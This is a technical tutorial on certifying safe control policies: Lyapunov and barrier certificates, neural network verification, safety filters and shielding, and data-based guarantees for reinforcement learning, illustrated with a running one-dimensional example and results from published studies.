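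A disturbance complicates the decrease condition, because $V$ may have to rise near the target. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give a version that allows for this. Let $\psi(w)$ measure the size of the disturbance, with $\psi(w) \le \nu$, and suppose that wherever $V(x) \le \rho$,

$$V\big(f(x,\pi(x),w)\big) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) + \psi(w)$$

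for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. If $\nu/\kappa \le \rho$, the set $V \le \rho$ is invariant. (The theorem also requires the next state to stay inside the region that the analysis covers.)

This condition reproduces both numbers in the running example. Take $V = |x|$ and $\psi(w) = |w|$, so that $\nu = 0.1$. In the unclipped range, $\kappa$ can be 0.5, which gives $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, the width of the band in which the state settles. Over the whole range up to 4.5, the limited push allows $\kappa$ to be at most $1/4.5 - 0.2 \approx 0.022$. Dividing 0.1 by the unrounded value of $\kappa$ gives 4.5, so the condition only just holds. For a range up to 4.6, the result is 5.75, which exceeds 4.6, so the proof correctly fails.

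### Which route to take

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the natural first choice for systems with up to about four state variables, because it finds the largest safe set and handles awkward obstacles without guesswork. It is also useful on a simplified version of a larger system, to measure how much of the safe set is left out by a certificate that takes less computation.

With more variables, a barrier function makes sense if safety is the only requirement and physical insight suggests a candidate, such as braking distance for a vehicle. A Lyapunov function is better suited to an existing policy that has to settle at a target, and its invariant sets can also prove safety.

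A *predictive safety filter* helps when the designer can certify only a small set around the target. At every step it searches for a plan that ends inside this set, which moves most of the computation from design time to run time. In the running example, suppose the small set is $|x| \le 1.4$ and the plan can react to each disturbance. A horizon of ten steps then certifies states up to 4.0, and twenty steps certify states up to 4.42. As the horizon grows, the certified set expands towards 4.5 from inside, so a short horizon certifies fewer states but its guarantee is still valid.

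### Learned certificates and the trouble with samples

When the policy is a neural network, the certificate is often a second network. A training program samples states, measures how badly each violates the Lyapunov or barrier condition, and adjusts the weights to reduce the violations. The result may satisfy the condition at every sampled state but violate it at states in between.

This can easily happen in the running example. Suppose a designer wrongly believes that the set $|x| \le 4.6$ is invariant. Only states with $|x| > 4.583$ can leave it in one step, and they make up 0.36% of the set. A test of 100 random states, each with the worst disturbance and the full push, will miss them about 70% of the time. States outside this thin strip are also affected, since a trajectory that starts at 4.55 can leave the set on the fourth step.

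Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, studied how quickly such gaps close. They learned certificates from recorded trajectories, without using the systems' equations. On a damped oscillator, the regions where the learned certificate failed shrank as they added trajectories. They also proved that the probability of a new trajectory violating the certificate falls roughly as $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories and $k$ is the effective number of parameters in the certificate. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the risk to about a tenth, but the risk never reaches zero.

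When the equations are unknown, a statistical guarantee may be the best available, but known equations make a stronger one possible. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) puts an interval around each prediction of a learned model, wide enough to contain the true next state with a chosen probability. It then checks whether the resulting range of states stays safe over a fixed number of steps.

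A condition checked only at sample points can be proved for the whole set by bounding how much it can change between them. In the running example, take the set $|x| \le 4.4$. Under the full push, the worst next state is 4.38, which leaves a margin of 0.02 at the edge. The worst next state changes by at most 1.2 units per unit of $x$, so checking points one-thirtieth of a unit apart is enough. That takes about 264 points in one dimension but more than 300 trillion in six, so this method has the same scaling problem as a grid.

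### Proving a property of a neural network

Verification programs avoid the uniform grid by checking whole regions of states instead of individual points. They calculate limits on the network's output across each region. If the condition holds for every output within those limits, it holds throughout the region. If the limits are too loose to decide, the program splits the region and checks each part.

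The clipped policy is small enough to verify by hand, because it is itself a neural network with two hidden units:

$$\pi(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.7x + 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.7x - 1)$$

Here $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise, a standard building block of neural networks. The claim to prove is that a state between 0 and 4.4 cannot go above 4.4 at the next step. (The lower limit is easy, and negative states follow by symmetry.)

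The crudest method bounds each term separately. The largest value of $1.2x$ is 5.28, the first ReLU is at least 1, the second is at most 2.08, and the disturbance is at most 0.1. Together these give an upper limit of 7.46, which is too high to prove the claim. The limit is loose because it combines the $1.2x$ of a large state with the first ReLU of a small one. Splitting the region in half proves the claim for states up to 2.2 but leaves the upper half undecided. After eight splits, the method proves the claim on all nine pieces. The two pieces nearest to 4.4 are less than 0.02 wide.

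*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of how the terms vary together. On this region the first ReLU always has a positive input, so it is exactly $0.7x + 1$. The input to the second runs from −1 to 2.08, and over that range the ReLU lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, which works out as $0.473x$. Substituting both gives

$$x_{k+1} \le 1.2x - 0.7x + 0.473x + 0.1 = 0.973x + 0.1$$

At $x = 4.4$ this is 4.38, so a single calculation proves the claim without any splitting. For a deep network, the program replaces each ReLU with such lines and works backwards from the output to the input, layer by layer. Li and colleagues compare the amount of computation to one gradient calculation in training, and their program can process tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also uses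 the curvature of the network, which makes each bound much tighter but takes slightly more computation.

To verify a Lyapunov function, the program checks the policy, the dynamics and $V$ together as one long formula. It accepts only box-shaped regions, whereas the set $V < \rho$ usually has a curved edge. The tutorial by Li and colleagues therefore rewrites the condition so that every state $x$ in a box must satisfy at least one of two statements:

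- $V(x) \ge \rho$, so the state is outside the set that the proof covers;
- $V$ falls by at least a fraction $\kappa$ in one step, and the next state is still in the box.

States very close to the target need separate treatment, because $V$ barely changes there and small errors in a learned $V$ can make it rise. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) treats them separately for a policy that levitates an iron ball, using a solver to prove the Lyapunov conditions over the main region and a linear approximation to establish stability close to the target.

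A verification run may prove the condition, find a state that violates it, or run out of time. A timeout gives no evidence about whether the policy is safe.

### Retraining on counterexamples

Searching for a violation before attempting a proof makes sense, because a single state from which the system can leave the set rules out a proof. The search starts from many states and follows the gradient towards larger violations. For the policy $u = -0.2x$ and the set $|x| \le 4.4$, it would soon reach $x = 4.4$, from which an outward disturbance moves the state to 4.5, outside the set.

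The training program can add this state to its data, adjust the networks and search again. This loop is called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*. It works well for removing the last few violations, but not for building a certificate from scratch. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong et al., 2025) tested it on a cart that balances a pole. Training runs that used counterexamples alone never produced a certificate that passed any of the paper's tests. When both networks were first trained on a mixture of states from inside and outside the estimated region of convergence, before turning to counterexamples, every run ended in a formal proof.

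The same experiment shows that a policy can behave well on samples without having a valid certificate. After the first stage alone, all the sampled trajectories converged in every run, yet a search found violations in every certificate. Random sampling also worked poorly for training, because random states nearly always fell outside the final region of convergence, which filled less than 1% of the training box.

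*Certified training* makes the verifier's bound part of the training objective, so the networks learn to satisfy the condition with enough margin for the bound to confirm it. On a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, this produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples, according to the tutorial by Li and colleagues.

### Sizes of system verified in 2025 and 2026

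Li and colleagues applied one method to systems of very different sizes in 2025, and their experiments indicate how the difficulty grows with size.

| System | State variables | Result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six benchmark settings, including pendulums and path tracking | 2 | Proof of convergence | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | Proof of convergence | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof that it stays in one set | 58 hours |
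| Two other aircraft models | 6 | No violation found, but no proof | – |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Violations of the certificate remain | – |

The older solver dReal, which tries to decide the exact formulas instead of bounding them, took between two minutes and eleven hours on the two-variable systems and returned no answer on the cart. It still works for small problems, including the iron ball, which has three state variables.

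For the three-dimensional quadrotor, more than a million sampled trajectories all converged, but a long enough search could still find states where the Lyapunov condition failed. Such states mean that there is no proof of stability, but they do not show that the policy is bad, because $V$ can rise briefly on a trajectory that later converges.

Verification time depends on more than the number of state variables. Vertovec and colleagues verified neural barrier functions on an old consumer graphics card. A network with 512 hidden units took about two and a half minutes and 9,142 regions, while one with 128 units took 36 minutes and just over three million regions on a harder problem. The solver dReal ran out of time on the 512-unit network. Most of the splitting happened where the barrier function was close to zero or only just met the continuous-time condition. A certificate with a comfortable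 margin is therefore much faster to check, even if it covers a slightly smaller set.

A stability proof applies only to the dynamics the verifier used. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark on the stability of a planar quadrotor under a neural policy. The benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so that more verification programs can handle the problem. A successful run proves that the policy stabilises this approximation. To extend the result to the original equations, the designer has to bound the difference between the two and include that bound in the disturbance.

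## Keeping a policy safe while it learns

Certifying one finished policy can take days of computation. A reinforcement learning program may try thousands of policies, many of them bad, before it settles on one, so certifying them all is impractical. Designers instead base the safety proof on something that stays fixed while the policy changes. They can restrict the actions the program can choose, or place a safety filter between the policy and the actuators. Either way, the guarantee covers every policy the program tries, even one that acts at random.

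### Choosing only among actions that lower a Lyapunov function

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, restricted the list of actions. They gave the learning program a few controllers, each of which lowers a Lyapunov function $L$ wherever it acts, and the program learned when to switch between them. Suppose that every allowed choice either takes the system into the target set or lowers $L$ by at least $\Delta$. Since $L$ is positive outside the target set, a system that starts at $s$ arrives there within

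$$\lceil L(s)/\Delta \rceil$$

steps, whatever the program chooses. On the way, $L$ never exceeds its starting value, which limits how far the system can stray.

One test used a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the pendulum has to swing back and forth to build up energy. In the simulation's units, the energy is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it balances upright, so $L$ is 2 minus the energy. Both safe controllers add energy by applying torque in the direction of motion, one with about twice the torque of the other. A second program was not restricted to these controllers. It could apply full torque in either direction, or use a linear controller that balances the pendulum near the top. During training, both programs took a random action 10% of the time.

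In its first ten training trials, the restricted program took 25.4 seconds on average to balance the pendulum. The unrestricted program took 317 seconds on average, and in 12% of those trials it did not balance the pendulum within the 900-second limit. Across 25 runs, each with 20,000 training trials and a test after every training trial, the restricted program's longest trial took 35.2 seconds.

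By the end of training, the order had reversed. The unrestricted program took 18.7 seconds in tests and the restricted one took 21.0. Perkins and Barto trace the difference to the turning points of the swing, where the pendulum hardly moves and so gains little energy. Pushing against the motion there turns the pendulum round sooner and saves time in the long run, but it briefly lowers the energy, which the restriction forbids. The disadvantage depends on the task, however. On a noisy version of the pendulum, the program with Lyapunov-based controllers was far better at first and still slightly better at the end.

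Adding safe controllers to the list without removing the others does not give the same protection. A third program could choose the safe controllers or constant torque. In its first ten tests, which had no random actions, it failed to balance the pendulum 4% of the time.

For a simulated robot arm with three joints, Perkins and Barto used a more flexible design that was already close to a safety filter. A controller without a proof of its own could act as long as it lowered $L$ fast enough, and otherwise a proven controller took over.

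Requiring $L$ to fall is stricter than requiring only safety. In the running example, take $L = |x|$. At $x = 4$ the next state can be as high as $4.9 + u$, so the action must be below −0.9 to guarantee that $L$ falls. An action of −0.4 is enough to stay within 4.5.

### The barrier-function filter

A barrier-function filter takes the action $u_{\text{req}}$ that the policy requests and finds the closest one that satisfies the barrier condition from the previous section:

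$$\min_{u}\; \|u - u_{\text{req}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad b\big(f(x,u,w)\big) \ge (1-\gamma)\,b(x) \;\text{ for every permitted } w$$

The action must also respect the actuator limits.

Suppose the policy requests $u = 0.5$ at $x = 4$ in the running example, with $b = 4.5 - |x|$ and $\gamma = 1$. The next state could reach $4.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 5.4$, which is over the limit of 5. The condition becomes $4.8 + u + 0.1 \le 4.5$, so the filter returns $u = -0.4$, the largest action that keeps the next state within 4.5. Under the worst disturbance, the state lands exactly on 4.5, where a full push is the only safe action. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the filter returns −0.65 at $x = 4$, and with $\gamma = 0.1$ it returns −0.85.

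This filter needs little computation because it looks only one step ahead. In continuous time it is usually the quadratic program described in the previous section. In discrete time the problem is still small, but it can be nonconvex, so a solver may return a suboptimal answer. A filter that uses a Hamilton-Jacobi value function in place of $b$ needs about as much computation at run time, since the value function, which takes far longer to compute, has already been computed.

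A safety filter needs more computation when several machines share a space, because each pair needs its own constraint. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that a joint filter for 20 robots, which make 190 pairs, took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available for each control step. The filter also needs the state and requested action of every robot in one place, so a lost radio link can disable it.

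### The predictive safety filter

Often nobody has a barrier function that is valid over the whole region in which the policy may move. The predictive safety filter needs only a small safe set $S_f$, and its search for a backup plan of $N$ actions that ends there takes this form:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{req}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_0 = x,\;\; x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_N \in S_f$$

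Every planned state and action must also be within its limits. The filter applies only $u_0$ and then plans again from the next state. If some safe plan begins with the policy's requested action, the filter applies that action unchanged.

With the small set from the previous section, $|x| \le 1.4$, and 20-step plans that react to each disturbance, the filter returns about −0.50 at $x = 4$. This is slightly stricter than −0.4 because the system must be able to reach $S_f$ from the next state in the remaining 19 steps, which is possible only for states up to about 4.40.

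Sometimes the solver finds no new plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, handle this by shortening the horizon. If a 20-step plan existed one step ago, its last 19 steps are still a valid plan, so the filter solves the problem again with $N = 19$, then 18 at the next step, and so on, until a full-length plan becomes available again or the system reaches $S_f$, where a simple controller takes over. This assumes an exact model. To allow for disturbances, the filter tightens the limits a little more at each step of the plan, which leaves room for later corrections. In their simulated pendulum task, the limits at the end of a 20-step plan are 38% tighter than the real ones.

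That pendulum had to swing up without passing 185 degrees, which rules out any real overshoot beyond the upright position at 180. The policy succeeded after eight training runs, about 30 seconds of motion in all, without breaking the limit. The same learning policy broke it when the filter was off. (The filter's model was itself learned and improved during training.)

The predictive filter requires the most computation of these methods at run time. For linear dynamics with flat-sided constraint sets, the planning problem is a quadratic program. For nonlinear dynamics, it is nonconvex and has to be solved again at every step, although a standard solver was fast enough to run in real time on the pendulum.

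### Model predictive shielding

Model predictive shielding replaces the search for a plan with a simulation of a fixed backup policy. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, developed it for known dynamics without disturbances. At each step the shield does the following:

1. It computes the state that the learned policy's action would lead to.
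2. From that state, it simulates the backup policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulation reaches a known invariant set without passing through a forbidden state, the shield applies the learned policy's action. Otherwise it applies the backup policy's action.

The system stays safe by induction because each step either moves to a state from which the backup policy can recover or continues a recovery that the shield has already checked. The shield solves no optimisation problem, and at each step it evaluates the backup policy and the dynamics at most $N$ times. If the computer runs out of time, it can safely treat the proposed next state as unrecoverable and use the backup action.

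The shield can be abrupt because it can only apply the requested action or the backup action. In the running example, suppose the backup policy is a full push and every simulated step includes the worst disturbance. With $N = 20$ and $x = 4$, a request of −0.5 passes unchanged, but a request of −0.45 fails the check and the shield applies −1.

Bastani's backup policy has two parts. A recovery policy, which can be a neural network, is meant to bring the machine to rest, and a linear controller with a certified invariant set then holds it there. The recovery policy needs no proof because the shield checks its result in every simulation. A poor recovery policy makes the shield intervene more often but doesn't make the system less safe.

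The experiment used a simulated cart that had to move right at a set speed while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. Both the learned policy and the recovery policy were small neural networks, trained on runs of 200 steps, and the shield simulated up to 100 steps ahead. Bastani tested three versions on 100 random runs each: the learned policy alone, the learned policy with the full shield, and the learned policy with a shield that had no recovery policy.

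In runs of 200 steps, all three were 100% safe, and the unshielded policy travelled furthest. In runs of 1,000 steps, both shielded versions were still 100% safe, but the unshielded policy's safety fell to almost zero. The learned policy had found a way of moving fast that worked for 200 steps, and nothing in its training penalised what happened afterwards.

Bastani defines the safety score as the share of visited states that are safe. By that definition, a policy that is safe for its first 200 steps should score at least 20% over 1,000 steps, so the near-zero score makes more sense as the share of whole runs that are safe. The invariant set came from a polynomial approximation of the cart's equations, so strictly speaking the theorem does not cover this system. The evidence for the shield here is 100 runs without a failure, which on their own show only that the failure rate is below about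 3%.

### Choosing a method

The methods handle the same policy output differently. The table shows what each does in the running example when the policy outputs 0.5 at $x = 4$.

| Method | Action applied | Needed in advance | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov restriction (state must move at least 0.05 closer to zero) | −0.95 or stronger | A Lyapunov function and actions that lower it | Almost none |
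| Barrier filter, γ = 1 | −0.40 | A valid barrier function | One small optimisation |
| Barrier filter, γ = 0.1 | −0.85 | A valid barrier function | One small optimisation |
| Predictive filter, 20 steps | −0.50 | A small safe set | A 20-step planning problem |
| Shielding, 20 steps | −1.00 | A backup policy and a small invariant set | A simulation of up to 20 steps |

The Lyapunov restriction is attractive when the system must reach a target and engineers already have several controllers that get it there, because it is the only method in the table that also guarantees arrival. A barrier filter suits systems with a valid barrier function, since it changes the policy's actions least and needs very little computation. Without a barrier function, engineers can choose between shielding, which relies on simulation, and a predictive filter, which relies on planning. Shielding suits a machine with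 an obvious way to stop, such as a car that can brake, or one whose dynamics are too awkward for a solver to handle in time. The predictive filter is worth the extra computation when abrupt switching would damage the machine or spoil the task.

### Learning from the action that was applied

A filter keeps the machine safe but can distort learning. In the running example, the policy requests 0.5, the filter applies −0.4, and the state stays within its limits. If the learning program records 0.5 as the action that led to this result, it learns that pushing outwards near the edge is harmless.

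*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) changes the learning step to avoid this. After each round of training, the method adds the filter's past corrections to the policy, so the next round starts from what the machine did. Storing every earlier correction would be impractical, so a second neural network approximates their sum. Its errors do not affect safety, because the current filter still checks the final action.

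The experiments used two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. In the first task, a simulated pendulum had to stay within one radian of upright, although the filter's initial model overstated both the pendulum's mass and its length by 40%. The method estimates the remaining model error from data, so its guarantee holds with a stated probability. With the filter, the pendulum never left the safe region during training. Without it, both algorithms badly violated the limit. Under the first policy, the filter held the pendulum at the edge of the safe region. By the last round, the policy brought it straight to upright with no correction from the filter.

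In the second task, the policy drove the fourth car in a line of five and had to keep at least two metres from its neighbours. No trial with the filter violated this limit, even with DDPG, which never learned to drive well in this task with or without the filter. Almost every trial without the filter had a collision, even late in training. Cheng and colleagues note that their method assumes a valid safe set, which is hard to find.

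*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not limit how good the final policy can become, although many engineers expect it to. The theorem treats the filter as part of the environment. It requires every training run to start in the largest safe set, and the filter to change an action only when the action could take the system out of that set. A policy optimal in this filtered environment then performs as well as the best safe policy, provided that the same filter stays in place after training. In the running example, the barrier filter with $\gamma = 1$ meets the theorem's requirement for the filter, but the one with $\gamma = 0.1$ does not.

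### No feasible action

A valid filter always has a safe action available as long as the system starts in the certified set and the disturbance stays within its bound. If the solver reports that no safe action exists, one of these assumptions has failed, the certificate is wrong, or the solver has failed. In the running example, if an oversized disturbance has moved the state to 4.6, even a full push could leave it at 4.62, so no action satisfies the condition.

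The software needs a fallback for when no available action satisfies the barrier condition. Cheng and colleagues make the condition a soft constraint and penalise the violation $\varepsilon$ with a weight of around $10^{12}$, so the filter breaks the condition only when necessary. If $\varepsilon$ never exceeds a maximum $\varepsilon_{\max}$, even in the region just outside the safe set, the system stays in a slightly larger set, where $b \ge -\varepsilon_{\max}/\gamma$. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second planning problem that always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works.

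Neither remedy can make an actuator stronger. In the running example, there is no larger set where the system can settle. If the state starts at 5, then even with a full push, the worst disturbance moves it to 5.1, 5.22 and 5.36, and the overshoot keeps growing.

To catch this problem, the log should record the solver's status, the size of $\varepsilon$ and, for a predictive filter, the horizon it used. A run of shrinking horizons means that the system is still following an old plan. Failures at the start of runs point to bad resets, while repeated failures in one region suggest that the certificate or the model is wrong there. Isolated failures near the boundary are more likely to come from disturbances larger than the assumed bound.

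### Excessive caution

A filter can be safe and still prevent the policy from doing its job. In the cart experiment, the shield without a recovery policy kept the pole up in every run, but the cart hardly moved, because the shield rejected any action that took the cart outside the small invariant set. Oh and colleagues warn that an overly restrictive safe set limits performance, and more training does not help if the best behaviour lies outside that set.

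The choice of $\gamma$ can have a similar effect. At $x = 3$ in the running example, doing nothing leads to 3.7 at worst, well within 4.5, but the filter with $\gamma = 0.1$ still requires a push of at least 0.55.

When a filter is too cautious, the logs contain frequent corrections far from the boundary, and the visited states fill only a small part of the certified set. Another sign is chattering, in which the policy keeps requesting an unsafe action, the filter keeps overriding it, and the system oscillates. The designer can raise $\gamma$, lengthen the horizon or train a better recovery policy. Training the policy with the filter on also helps with chattering, because overrides then affect the policy's reward.

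### A policy that depends on its filter

A policy trained behind a filter may be dangerous without it. At $x = 4$ in the running example, every request above −0.4 produces the same action and therefore the same reward, so training doesn't favor −0.4 over 0.5 or 1. Researchers call this *action aliasing*. The filter also keeps the system away from states just outside the safe set, so the policy never learns to recover from them.

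Gadipudi and colleagues used a standard algorithm to train a policy for simulated robots that must reach their goals without colliding, with a safety filter on during training. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of runs.

The simplest remedy is to keep the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and in use, so the policy can find strategies that rarely trigger it. But for a large team of robots, the filter may be too slow or need too much communication. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore transferred its behaviour to the policy. Their program learned only from the actions the filter had applied. They also generated artificial near-collision states, computed the filter's output for each, and trained the policy to imitate it.

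The resulting policies, which sensed only their surroundings, had no collisions in 1,800 test runs without a filter. Versions that observed the whole scene had collisions in up to 8.3% of runs in the most crowded setting. For robots whose actions set their velocity directly, a theorem also shows that if the policy misses the continuous-time barrier condition by at most $\nu$ at every step, $b$ never falls below $-\nu/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the condition's rate constant. Small errors therefore do not add up, and a large enough safety margin covers them.

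A policy's dependence on the filter is easy to overlook because the filtered runs look safe and earn good rewards. The log should therefore contain both the requested and the applied action. If the gap between them stops shrinking during training, the policy still relies on the filter. In Cheng and colleagues' pendulum task, the gap kept shrinking. Even a small gap doesn't show that the policy can do without the filter, since the recorded runs may contain few difficult states. A better test is to pick states near the boundary, whether or not the system visited them, and calculate how far the requested action falls short of the barrier condition. With $\gamma = 1$, a request of 0.5 at $x = 4$ falls short by 0.9.

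## How much historical data a known model saves

The proofs and filters described so far need few recorded runs because the equation for the dynamics supplies most of the information. If the dynamics are unknown, every claim about a policy has to rest on trajectories, so comparing the two cases shows how much data a known model saves.

### What a guarantee costs without a model

Suppose that each run of a policy earns a *return*, the total reward over the run, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The engineers want to be 95% sure that the true mean return is at most 0.05 below the average they observe. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, the average of $n$ independent runs exceeds the true mean by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this to 5% gives

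$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 600$$

A safety claim usually takes more runs. Engineers need about 3,000 runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of runs break a limit, and about 30,000 to show the same for 0.01%.

Both counts are for one policy, chosen before the runs begin. If the engineers try 20 policies and want all 20 bounds on the mean return to hold at once, each bound can use only a twentieth of the 5% error allowance. That raises the count to about 1,200 runs per policy, or 24,000 in total. Each run also puts an unproven policy in control of the machine.

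### Judging a new policy by old trajectories

*Off-policy evaluation* avoids running the new policy. It estimates the policy's mean return from historical data, usually by *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to the trajectories that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If a policy chooses its actions at random with probabilities $\pi(u \mid x)$, the probability of a particular trajectory with $H$ steps is

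$$p_\pi = d(x_0)\prod_{k=0}^{H-1} \pi(u_k \mid x_k)\,P(x_{k+1} \mid x_k, u_k)$$

where $d$ gives the probability of the starting state and $P$ stands for the dynamics. The trajectory's weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one:

$$w = \prod_{k=0}^{H-1} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(u_k \mid x_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u_k \mid x_k)}$$

The dynamics appear in both probabilities and cancel, so an analyst can calculate $w$ without knowing how the system responds. If the old policy has some chance of taking every action that the new one might take, the average of $w$ times the return is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's mean return.

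The method's weakness is that $w$ is a product with one factor per step. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin, and the new policy always takes the first. A 20-step trajectory then has a nonzero weight only if the old policy took the first action at every step, which happens once in $2^{20}$, or about a million, trajectories. With 100,000 trajectories, there is a 91% chance that none matches the new policy, and the estimate is then zero. If one does match and its return is 0.8, the estimate is 8.4, although the true value cannot exceed 1. An analyst who wanted 600 matching trajectories would have to collect about 630 million.

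Similar policies are easier to compare. A common rule of thumb estimates how many runs of the new policy the data is worth by dividing the number of trajectories by the average squared weight. If the new policy takes the first action 60% of the time instead of 50%, 100,000 trajectories are worth roughly 46,000 runs when each has 20 steps, but only about 39 when each has 200.

Importance sampling also needs randomness in the old policy, which many control logs lack. If the historical data in the running example come from $u = -0.7x$, the recorded action matches that of $u = -0.8x$ only at $x = 0$. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the estimate is then too low on average, so a lower bound based on it remains valid. Here that bound is zero, which is uninformative because the return cannot be negative.

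### From an estimate to a guarantee

Hoeffding's inequality works badly with importance weights because it depends on the largest value a weighted return could take. Thomas tried it, along with other bounds of this kind, on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The old policy took 28 steps on average and the new one took 7. Some of the lower bounds on the mean return came out below $-10^{45}$, even though the mean return was between 0 and 1.

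Thomas replaces each weighted return $X$ with $\min(X, c)$ for some threshold $c$. Capping can only reduce the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true one, and it depends on $c$ instead of the largest possible weight. The method uses a small part of the data to choose $c$ and the rest to compute the bound. It allowed an error rate of 5%, but in Thomas's tests the bounds were almost never wrong, so they were looser than necessary. Bootstrapping, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data, gave much tighter bounds, with error rates usually near 5% but sometimes well above it.

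Searching for a better policy raises the problem of multiple comparisons again, because among thousands of policies some will look good by luck. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, therefore split the data, using a fifth of the trajectories to pick one candidate and the rest to test it. Their program returns the candidate if the lower bound on its performance reaches a level set by the user, and otherwise returns "no solution found".

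The guarantee is that the program returns a policy below the required level with probability at most $\delta$. As Thomas's dissertation explains, this does not mean that a policy the program has returned is good with probability at least $1 - \delta$. A program that returns "no solution found" 95% of the time and a terrible policy the other 5% satisfies the guarantee for $\delta = 0.05$, yet every policy it returns is bad.

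### Advertisements and insulin

Thomas's largest test was in online advertising. It used a simulator of visitors' behaviour that Adobe Research had fitted to real data from a Fortune 20 company's website. The simulator described each visitor with ten numbers. On each of ten visits, the policy chose between two groups of advertisements, and a click earned a reward of 1. The old policy got 4.32 clicks per 1,000 visits, while a policy that chose at random got 2.7.

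The historical data were 100,000 trajectories, 90% from the old policy and 10% from the random one. From these, Thomas's method computed a 95% lower bound of 4.47 clicks per 1,000 visits for a new policy. That is enough to justify switching, but it confirms an improvement of only 3%. Thomas ran the new policy in the simulator 2 million times and measured its true rate as 4.96, an improvement of about 15%.

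A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can easily supply 100,000 trajectories, but a robot that needs a minute per run would take 69 days of running nonstop to collect as many.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), applied the approach to type 1 diabetes. The policy was a rule for how much insulin to inject before a meal, and a detailed metabolic simulator played the patient. Each history covered one day. The user supplies a function $r'$ that scores a day, with lower scores for low blood sugar and especially low ones for dangerous lows. If $\theta_0$ is the initial policy, $\theta$ the one that the algorithm returns and $D$ the data, the requirement is

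$$\Pr\big(g(\theta) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta, \qquad g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r' \mid \theta_0] - \mathbb{E}[r' \mid \theta]$$

where the probability is over the random data $D$. In words, the algorithm may make low blood sugar worse with probability at most $\delta$. The user only has to recognise a bad day, and does not need to know which policies cause one.

The comparison algorithm also used importance sampling, but it returned the policy with the best predicted performance. Its reward penalised low blood sugar too, yet over 200 trials it often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The constrained algorithm never did, and it safely improved on the initial policy with one to five months of data. Its guarantee is approximate because, according to Thomas and colleagues, it relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as treating an average as normally distributed.

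Five months is only about 150 daily histories, far fewer than in the advertising test. One likely reason is that a day of blood sugar readings always gives some information about the policy, whereas most visitors never click. A day also includes only a few meals, which keeps the number of dosing decisions small.

### Designing and certifying on the same data

Setting data aside for a test has a price. A larger test set gives a tighter bound, but leaves less data for designing the policy. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe a method that uses nearly all the data for both purposes:

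1. Design a rough policy from a few data points, or just one.
2. Test the policy on every remaining point and find the one where it breaks the requirement most badly.
3. Move that point to a training list and redesign the policy using the list.
4. Repeat until the policy meets the requirement on every point that is not on the list.

A short final list means that a policy designed from a handful of points also works on all the others, which is evidence that it will work on new ones. If there are $N$ points and $k$ of them end up on the list, then with confidence $1 - \delta$ the probability of failure on a new point is at most the $\varepsilon$ that solves

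$$\delta \sum_{j=1}^{N-k} \frac{\binom{N-j}{k}}{(1-\varepsilon)^{j}} = N\binom{N}{k}$$

For 600 points and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.75% if the list is empty and about 3.6% if it contains ten points. The bound holds for any design procedure and any data distribution, as long as the points are drawn independently from that distribution.

One test used a system much like the running example, with a single state variable, the equation $x_{k+1} = 0.8x_k + 0.1u_k + w_k$ and a linear policy. The policy had to keep the total cost of a nine-step run below a threshold. With 128 data points, Pick-to-Learn gave an average upper bound of 29% on the failure rate, and the actual rate was 16%. PAC-Bayes, an older method that penalises policies for departing from a prior guess, gave a bound of 35% and an actual rate of 18%.

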